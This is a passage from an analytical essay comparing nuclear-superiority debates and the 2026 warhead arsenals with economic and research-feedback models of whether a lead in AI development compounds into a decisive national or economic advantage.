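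Both sides cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba, Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew them. Henry Kissinger later recalled that the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 truly strategic weapons at the time, compared with about 2,000 American ones. But Ruiz and Preble say Kennedy came out of the crisis thinking nuclear superiority wasn't worth pursuing.

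Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, gave the most developed account of how a larger arsenal could help. He starts from brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives in. A state that would suffer less in the war can accept a higher risk. Suppose both sides value the prize at 5, and war would do 100 in damage to one and 50 to the other. The first should give in once the chance of war exceeds 5%, and the second once it exceeds 10%.

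The size of the effect depends on how much the two sides' losses would differ. Suppose one side would lose 77 and the other 72, the percentages of industry destroyed by 800 and 200 warheads in the Pentagon's table. The limits are then 6.5% and 6.9%, a difference that gives hardly any bargaining advantage. Kroenig's mechanism works only if a larger arsenal substantially reduces its owner's losses, or if leaders believe it would.

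Kroenig tested the theory on 52 pairs of nuclear states in crises. He found that the state with more warheads was more likely to win, even after controlling for conventional military strength and for which states get into crises. He also found some evidence that the state with more at stake was more likely to win.

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed his data in *Survivability, Not Superiority* and found that an arsenal's survivability mattered more than its size. They also warned against drawing firm conclusions from so small a sample, since the results changed with the statistical model. Pairs from the same crisis also aren't independent, so 52 pairs contain less information than 52 separate crises would.

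*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) concludes that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools for compellent threats, which are meant to force an adversary to change its behavior. Such threats work best when the challenger could seize what it wants or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons destroy territory without occupying it, and using them would do the attacker great political damage even if nobody could retaliate.

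The figures in their later book, as Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* reports them, cover 210 threats:

| Who made the threat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| States without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Nuclear states threatening a state without them | 16% |

Nuclear states succeeded ten times, which implies that they made about 50 of the threats. Other states made about 160. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 25 percentage points lower for nuclear states to one point higher. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a large nuclear advantage in raw success rates, but they don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective.

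The researchers disagree partly because they asked different questions. Kroenig compared the sizes of two nuclear arsenals and asked which side won the crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that did not, and asked whether the target gave in to a demand. Nuclear threats could usually fail even if, between two nuclear states, the one with more warheads tends to do better.

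The result also depends on how particular cases are coded. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* on their book, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley asks which state was the "challenger" in the Cuban crisis. If it was the United States, which demanded that the missiles be removed, a state with a larger arsenal made a successful compellent threat. If it was the Soviet Union, which had put them there, the crisis looks more like a failed Soviet challenge. The data include only ten nuclear successes, so recoding a few cases would change the result noticeably.

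Success rates also don't measure how much states ask for. In an example from the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90% of a disputed good, weak states demand 30%, and each gets its way half the time. Their success rates are identical, but strong states gain 45% on average and weak ones 15%. If nuclear weapons embolden states to demand more, they could bring large gains that a count of successful threats would miss.

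Selection causes a related problem. A weaker state that expects to lose will often concede before any public crisis begins, so the crises in the data disproportionately involve weaker states with unusual resolve. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, therefore separate crises that the target could have avoided from those that took it by surprise. They expect nuclear advantages to matter in the surprise cases, because the target could not take them into account beforehand. They put the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. In avoidable crises, the two sides are well matched by the time the crisis starts, so nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals, as Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*.

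*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers the more general explanation that nuclear crises differ in kind, so the answer depends on which cases a researcher includes. That seems right, and it leaves McNamara's claim about Soviet aggressiveness unproven. There have been too few crises between nuclear states to isolate the effect of arsenal size, and the evidence that survivability matters comes from the same small dataset as the evidence that superiority does.

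### The arsenals of 2026

The number of weapons governments build is also evidence, since they have had eight decades to decide how many are worth paying for. Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 appear below. The stockpile consists of warheads a state could use, and the inventory adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 | Inventory, January 2026 |
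|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 | 4,012 | 12,187 |

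Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have between 60 and 620 usable warheads, and none of them has tried to match Russia or the United States, which together hold 83% of the global stockpile. This fits fairly well with the claim that returns to nuclear weapons saturate, although cost and access to nuclear material also limit what smaller states can build. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

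The smaller arsenals aren't static, however. India's grew slightly in 2025, Britain has raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260, and North Korea has promised "exponential" growth. Kristensen and Korda think the most important motive for modernisation is probably to keep a secure second-strike capability as rivals improve their weapons and defences. Ageing weapons, lobbying, the attraction of new capabilities and the lack of treaties also play a part.

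### Why is China building more?

China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other nuclear state, after decades of keeping a small force with its warheads stored apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda count about 475 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than either the United States or Russia has. But SIPRI notes that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either country has now.

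The Chinese government says it keeps its nuclear capabilities at the minimum that national security requires, and in November 2025 it reaffirmed its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The details of its build-up give this claim some support. China has about 320 silos for DF-31B missiles, but Kristensen and Korda assign only 150 warheads to them. An attacker that couldn't tell which silos held warheads would have to target all of them. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, nearly half of the roughly 1,370 on deployed US ballistic missiles.

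China may also be preparing to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands. According to the US Defense Department, its early-warning satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

Suppose a surprise attack destroyed every Chinese silo, bomber and storage site, 90% of the mobile intercontinental missiles and all but one of the six missile submarines. About 19 warheads on mobile missiles and 12 on the submarine would survive, assuming China had already loaded them. With 80% reliability, about 25 would reach their targets, before any losses to missile defences. Launching the 150 silo warheads on warning would add 120 to that total. China could therefore increase its retaliation almost sixfold without building another warhead, but it would risk starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

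Twenty-five warheads would be ample by Bundy's standard but far too few by McNamara's. A Chinese planner who shared McNamara's view of deterrence would therefore have good reason to expand China's arsenal, even without wanting to match the United States.

Chinese leaders may instead want the leverage in a crisis that Kroenig thinks larger arsenals provide. A bigger force might make an American president more reluctant to intervene in a war over Taiwan, even if a smaller one could already destroy several American cities. China could also want the prestige of a superpower's arsenal. These motives are hard to tell apart with the existing evidence because the same silos and submarines would serve all of them. China has put fewer warheads on each missile than it probably could, which is some evidence against a plan to disarm the United States but little evidence about whether it wants leverage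 in a crisis.

The future size of the force should be more informative. A state that wants only assured retaliation can stop building once enough of its warheads would survive an attack, unless its rivals find better ways to destroy or intercept them. A state that wants leverage from relative numbers has reason to keep building whenever its rival does. American advocates of a larger arsenal already cite China's expansion as a reason to deploy more warheads, so China may keep building whether it wants assured retaliation or leverage.

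## How could a lead in AI feed its own growth?

The claim that a lead in AI compounds rests largely on the idea that AI systems can do some of the work of building their successors. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and self-reinforcing progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that this outcome is certain. In their models, even AI that could do all the research might not set off an explosion, because the difficulty of making new discoveries may grow faster than the AI's ability to make them.

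### How the research loop works

An AI developer trains a model and then runs many copies of it on its own chips. Some of the copies work as researchers, writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. The improvements that they and their human colleagues find go into the next model, which is better at research. It may also need less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies. This larger, more skilled workforce then helps build the following model.

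Most of the literature concentrates on software, meaning algorithms, training data and code, because improving it doesn't require new chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. Income from AI can also pay for more chips, but that loop is slower. The group, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers now employ.

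Computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips without causing explosive growth. According to Chan and colleagues, AI may differ in the share of the work it could take over. A better model speeds up only the research that AI does, so each improvement would speed up research far more if AI did nearly all of it than if AI did a tenth.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways a better model helps AI research. Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the developer gets a huge AI workforce that still has to wait for humans to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. The feedback loop can sustain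 itself only if both improve fast enough.

### When does the loop speed up?

Each round of improvement makes the next one easier by adding researchers, but also harder by using up the easiest discoveries. The returns parameter, r, compares the two effects. Each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

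Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency doubles the workforce. With r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the previous one, and twice as many researchers supply it in the same time. With r = 2, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much effort, so the doubled workforce finishes sooner. With r = 0.5, each takes four times as much effort, and the doubled workforce needs twice as long. In general,

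length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

The formula assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a given time. If they get in one another's way, the changes are gentler but the threshold is still 1. Starting from a first doubling that takes six months, the successive doublings last this many months:

| Returns (r) | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
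|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.25 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

When returns (r) are below 1, efficiency keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last, while above 1 each doubling takes less time. At r = 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 20 months, so returns can't stay at 2 forever.

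### What are the returns in practice?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in 2025 that r lies between 1 and 4, by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later gave a central estimate of 1.2. Ege Erdil and colleagues had got a lower figure from computer chess in 2024. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made estimates for language models and computer vision, which they discuss in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Tadepalli collects these figures and adds a new one:

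| Estimate | Basis | Central | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

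Most of the central figures are a little above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. Tadepalli's calculation, for example, uses a fall of about 2.5-fold a year in the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance, and growth of about 2.4-fold a year in staff at leading developers. The ratio of those rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. The equivalent figure for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. This result depends on the ranges chosen and on the model being right, so it isn't a 49% probability of an intelligence explosion.

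Whether the estimated returns exceed the threshold can depend on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill first counted published papers, which gave the 1.89 for language models. But that count misses ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that language models now rely on. They also measured effort by the growth of OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power, which implies returns of about 0.96, just below the threshold. That measure leaves out academics, whose numbers probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

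Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns of 1.2 to 1.9 held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a more cautious forecast, with a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

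Most of these estimates assume that AI does all the research. Tadepalli's depends on how fast AI takes over the work, and in that model people always do some of it. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for partly automated research. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI over a period when the index rose 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so it could still reach 15%.

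### What does a constant time lag do to the gap?

Suppose a follower stays a fixed number of months behind. If capability doubles every D months and the lag is L months, then

capability ratio = 2^(L ÷ D)

| Time lag | Capability doubles every 6 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |

The top row assumes that the lag stays at six months while progress speeds up sixfold. That would happen if the follower took the same path as the leader half a year later and neither learned from the other. If the lag shrinks from six months to one, as the doubling time does, the ratio stays at 2. If the lag shrinks only to three months, the ratio rises to 8.

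The formula also assumes that the leader has kept up the faster pace for the whole lag. During an acceleration it hasn't, so the gap is smaller than the formula gives. In the earlier example, with returns of 2 and a follower six months behind, the leader's software starts out 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. After the leader's fifth doubling, nearly 17 months later, it is about 7 times as efficient. The formula would give 16 for a doubling time of six weeks.

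With returns of 0.8 and the same constant lag, the ratio instead falls from 2.3 to 1.4 over five doublings. A fixed lag widens the ratio only while progress accelerates, and when progress slows, the ratio shrinks even though the follower is still the same number of days behind.

Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months. If a leader made three years of progress in one year, at a steady rate, a seven-month lag would amount to 21 months of progress at the old pace.

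### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one project could get a decisive lead without any sudden jump in AI. A "soft takeoff" here is something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies and countries taking part. The usual view was that competitors in a soft takeoff would always stay too close behind for any project to pull far ahead.

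Kokotajlo thought that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered the world on several occasions. Ironclad steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology progressed 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would have the same effect, and leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies. He also doubted that spying and leaks would speed up as much as the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project that built the first atomic bomb, and still took four more years to build its own.

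One objection was that a single project would then have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it would only have to keep some of its discoveries secret, because it could use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own. He put the chance that some project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 30%.

He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had made a serious mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while the lag stays fixed, as when two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most ideas are public, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance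 grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so it is one year behind. Then progress speeds up tenfold, with both gaining 900 public ideas a year and the leader finding another 100 in secret. A year later the lead has doubled to 200 ideas, but the follower is less than three months behind.

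His revised view was that leads in time shorten automatically as general progress speeds up, unless the leader produces much of that progress itself. He guessed that having 30% of the strategically relevant research inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. When a reader asked whether power depends more on the lead in ideas than on the lead in time, he answered "maybe". The distinction matters a lot because the lead in ideas doubled in the example.

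Automating AI research makes it easier for a lead to feed its own growth. Automated researchers work for whoever owns the chips they run on, and that owner need not publish their discoveries. As automated researchers take over more of the work, a larger share of progress could become private to each developer.

### Can AI labour replace experiments?

The most serious objection to the loop is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill treat research as a mixture of labour and computing power, and estimate from developers' spending that computing power counts for about two thirds. On that estimate, if the number of researchers rises eightfold with the same chips, research output only doubles, because 8^(1/3) = 2. The effective returns fall to a third of the original estimate, from 1.89 to 0.63. The loop would accelerate only if the original returns were above 3, which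 is near the top of even the most generous ranges.

The main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an improved algorithm trains the same model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that size. This helps only if small experiments stay informative. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Developers predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, though some improvements work only at large scale.

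Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that the efficiency of the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain might come from a handful of changes that help more at greater scale, and that most software progress might come from better data. If progress does depend on scale, developers who stopped adding chips might find that their algorithms stopped improving too. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because their computing power was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different ones.

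Better data may also be hard to produce. In mathematics and programming, a model can make its own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers, but Chan and colleagues note that fields like biology may need slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. So a leader's AI could improve quickly at AI research but more slowly at, say, designing weapons.

Training time is a further limit, since large runs can last three months or more. If each generation of models needs a new run of that length, doubling capability every month would require each generation to be eight times better than the last. Developers can partly avoid this by improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but it isn't clear how much they can gain this way. The 64-fold gap in the table therefore looks unachievable unless most improvements need neither long training runs nor larger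 experiments.

### What if ideas get harder to find?

The returns parameter already accounts for discoveries getting harder. Returns of 1.2 mean that the growing workforce more than makes up for the added difficulty. So rising difficulty is an objection only if discoveries get harder faster than they used to.

The gains from using AI to improve AI might run out. Some past gains were available only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, and so can get at most twice as fast. AI could make rapid progress in areas like this until no improvements are left. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while but not forever.

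A temporary burst of growth could still open a large gap. Suppose returns are 2 and software efficiency can double only ten more times. A leader whose first doubling takes six months reaches the limit in about 20 months. At that point its software is more than 100 times as efficient as that of a follower six months behind. The follower reaches the same limit six months later and closes the gap, but the leader would have had that time to use its advantage.

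### Does the slowest human task hold everything back?

If AI does 90% of research tasks instantly, people still have to do the other 10%. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowly come to make up most of the total cost. How much it limits research depends on how well extra work on the automated tasks can make up for less work on the others. Tadepalli's model gives the maximum output of a human research staff with unlimited AI labour, as a multiple of the same staff's output without AI. The table compares Tadepalli's baseline, which allows some substitution between tasks, with the case where research needs every task in fixed proportions.

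| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit with fixed proportions | Limit with some substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

The limit rises without end as AI takes over the remaining tasks, so the important factor is how fast AI takes them over. Tadepalli estimates this from the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling would automate about 60% of the remaining human work. Better software accounts for a little under half of the increase and more computing power for the rest, but even the software part alone is more than fast enough in the baseline estimate.

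The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a task's length shows how hard it is for AI. The estimate is based on 96 tasks with measured completion times. Deciding which question is worth a year's work may be hard for reasons that completion time doesn't measure, and Chan and colleagues say there is no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate.

A researcher at METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems and timed those tasks, argues that an engineer who produces eight times as much code doesn't do eight times as much research, because writing code is only part of the job. The researcher guesses that overall progress would only double when AI makes each researcher about 3.5 times as productive. A leader whose engineers write code several times faster than before may therefore be pulling away from its rivals much more slowly than its code output suggests.

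## When does a lead in AI widen, and when does it close?

A lead in AI widens only if being ahead speeds up the leader more than diffusion speeds up the follower. Two economic models help work out which effect is larger. One compares the growth of whole economies, and the other, by Sytsma, models a leading bloc and a following one.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson made the growth argument for Forethought in August 2025, using the formula introduced earlier, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which the larger economy grows faster. If k is 0.01 per year, a leader of size 2 starts out growing at 2% a year and a follower of size 1 at 1%. After 40 years the leader's output is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10 and the follower's is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.67. The leader's output has gone from 2 times the follower's to 6 times, and the leader is growing at 10% a year while the follower is growing at 1.7%.

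A much smaller lead would eventually be enough. In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's. At 3% growth, that puts the leader about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead as both economies speed up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times larger and produces more than 99% of the two countries' combined output. This would require far faster growth than in recent history, when output doubled roughly every 30 years. Davidson thinks such growth is plausible after AGI, and that the stock of robots and other physical infrastructure might eventually double within weeks.

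Davidson's own objections concern trade and diffusion, which the formula leaves out.

### Why the leader would need half the world's output

If countries trade freely, growth compounds across the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could trade with one another, and their 75% would outgrow its 25%. Forethought therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It could then refuse to trade and still pull ahead, which would give it a strong negotiating position.

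Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce most of the world's output by itself. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce 73% of the total. Britain is a weak precedent, since it took four centuries and ended with only 8%.

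An alliance seems the easier route to a majority of world output. Davidson puts the shares at 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These total 50.5%, so the group would lose its majority if Canada left. A thin majority also grows slowly. Suppose a bloc has 55% of world output and starts out growing at 3% a year, and the rest of the world follows the same growth formula. The bloc's share would reach 61% after 20 years and 76% after 30, so its members would have to stay together for a long time before they gained much.

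Members of the larger bloc might also worry about being outgrown next. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output by two thirds, so a country with more than half of world output still has more than half. But the losses might not be equal. If a leader with 60% of world output loses two thirds of it and the rest of the world loses only half, the two sides end up with equal output.

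The time a leader needs to recover from a sacrifice also depends on how fast it is already growing. A threefold loss takes about 1.6 doublings to recover, which is nearly 50 years at the historical pace but only 19 months if output doubles every year. Davidson's point that a short sacrifice could secure lasting dominance therefore applies only after growth has sped up enormously. He thinks the leader is more likely to pull away gradually than suddenly.

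### How much diffusion would the follower need?

Davidson's main objection is diffusion, meaning that followers can copy technologies the leader had to discover. This is partly how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. Even an announcement can help followers. When OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model did better the more computing power it used to answer, it became much easier for others to build similar systems.

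Forethought also gives a less obvious reason to expect diffusion. A country that leads in AGI would have plenty of cognitive labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be somewhere else. If the US led, its AI companies would make the most money by, for example, instructing German workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots there. Buyers' countries would also learn something about the technology from each sale. The price wouldn't reflect that, so competing companies would keep selling unless their government stopped them.

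Adding diffusion to the growth formula shows how much diffusion the follower needs. As an invented example, suppose that copying raises the follower's annual growth rate by 0.03 × ln(leader's output ÷ follower's output), or about two percentage points when the leader's output is twice the follower's. As before, the starting sizes are 2 and 1, and k is 0.01.

| Year | Leader's output | Ratio without copying | Ratio with copying |
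|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 45 | 20 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 48 | 50 | 26 | 4.5 |

The gap narrows for about 24 years, and an observer during that time would reasonably conclude that diffusion was outpacing the leader's growth. Then the gap widens again, because the leader's growth keeps accelerating and the pace of copying doesn't. Copying would have to speed up in proportion to the leader's growth to keep the ratio at 2. We can therefore infer little about what would happen during an acceleration from evidence that followers are catching up today.

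It isn't clear whether copying would speed up. A follower with good AI could use it to take apart the leader's products, and copying a finished product should be easier than inventing it. But if the follower's AI is much worse, human engineers may have to do the work, and the product could be obsolete before they finish. Spying might not keep pace either. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo points out that rivals in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal from an entire economy, whereas a single company might hoard the important ideas about AI for the few years that matter.

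A simpler model shows how diffusion can limit a gap without closing it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on an index and assumes that diffusion removes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the leader advances at speed ν, the follower's own research advances at speed a, and δ is the share that diffusion removes, then

change in gap per month = ν − a − δ × gap

The gap stops changing when it equals (ν − a) ÷ δ. With a = 1 and δ = 0.1, a leader moving at speed 2 ends up 10 points ahead, and one moving at speed 5 ends up 40 points ahead. If both countries' research becomes ten times faster, the final gap becomes ten times as large, unless diffusion also becomes ten times faster, in which case the final gap stays the same.

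The same equation implies that a follower can't overtake by copying alone, because there is less to copy as it gets closer. In the example with a 10-point gap, the follower is five months behind but would need about seven months to draw level if the leader stopped. In his main scenario, Gan calculates that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. He derives both figures by assuming a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, so they aren't measurements.

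Forethought concludes that a bloc could probably outgrow the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted a short-term loss, and made a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. Davidson thinks the most likely candidate is the United States and its allies, who could extend their controls on exports of AI chips to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also do it. He is unsure whether diffusion would prevent it, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force.

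Even a huge economic lead might be temporary, because growth eventually runs into physical limits and followers can then catch up. Davidson suggests a leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. But he doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

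### Decisive economic advantage

According to Sytsma's RAND report, published in February 2026, a lead can last even if the leader produces less than half the world's output, provided that feedback is strong enough to outweigh the forces that close gaps. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. A small lead can qualify if it is growing, but a shrinking lead doesn't, however large it is. The advantage need not be permanent, since conditions can change.

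The model measures each gap as a logarithm. A gap of 0 means that the two blocs are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. There are three gaps, in the quality of AI technology (Δx), in how widely each bloc deploys it (Δz) and in hardware (Δh):

change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + βΔz

change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)

change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

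The quality gap grows if the leader learns from wider deployment, the deployment gap grows if better AI is easier to deploy, and the hardware gap grows if higher income pays for more chips and data centres. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent a temporary head start that fades after three months to two years. The τ term applies only when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware allows. In that case Δh also replaces Δz in the first equation, because a bloc learns only from the AI it can run.

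| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a quality gap closes (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.1 |
| β | How much deployment improves quality | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much quality increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to a lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
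| τ | How tightly hardware limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The most important parameter is λx, which measures the net effect of AI research feedback and diffusion on the quality gap. At −0.14, diffusion is stronger, and the gap halves about every five years if nothing else acts on it. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than diffusion helps the follower, and the gap widens whatever the other parameters are.

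When λx is negative, the lead can still widen if the other loops are strong enough. With plentiful hardware, the gap widens if

βρ > λxλz

A lead in AI widens when the feedback loop between deployment and quality is stronger than the forces that close gaps. A deployment gap of 1 can sustain a quality gap of β ÷ |λx|, and a quality gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ ÷ |λz|. If the product of those two numbers is more than 1, each trip around the loop leaves a larger gap than before. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

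With scarce hardware, the leader has to buy more of it before it can deploy more AI. Income then does the work that better technology did in the other loop, and the gap widens if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With a hardware moat, the leader spends its income on hardware, which allows wider use, and wider use improves the technology and raises income again. Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead, because the follower has less income to buy hardware with. The follower could therefore fall behind even if it copied every algorithm.

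Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented cases. In the "scaling wall", advantages fade fast and hardware severely limits deployment. The "stable gap" has moderate values throughout. The "development flywheel" also has fast diffusion, but deployment and quality reinforce each other very strongly. Applying the condition for scarce hardware to them gives:

| Case | λx | λh | β | μ | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Result |
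|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Closes |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.015 | Closes |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Widens |

If hardware stays scarce and investment responds quickly to income, the equations imply that the gap eventually halves about every three years in the scaling wall but only about every 32 years in the stable gap, where a follower would still be far behind a generation later. In the development flywheel, the gap doubles about every four and a half years. Because the gaps are logarithms, each doubling squares the ratio between leader and follower. A leader with twice the follower's income would later have four times as much, then 16 times, then 256 times.

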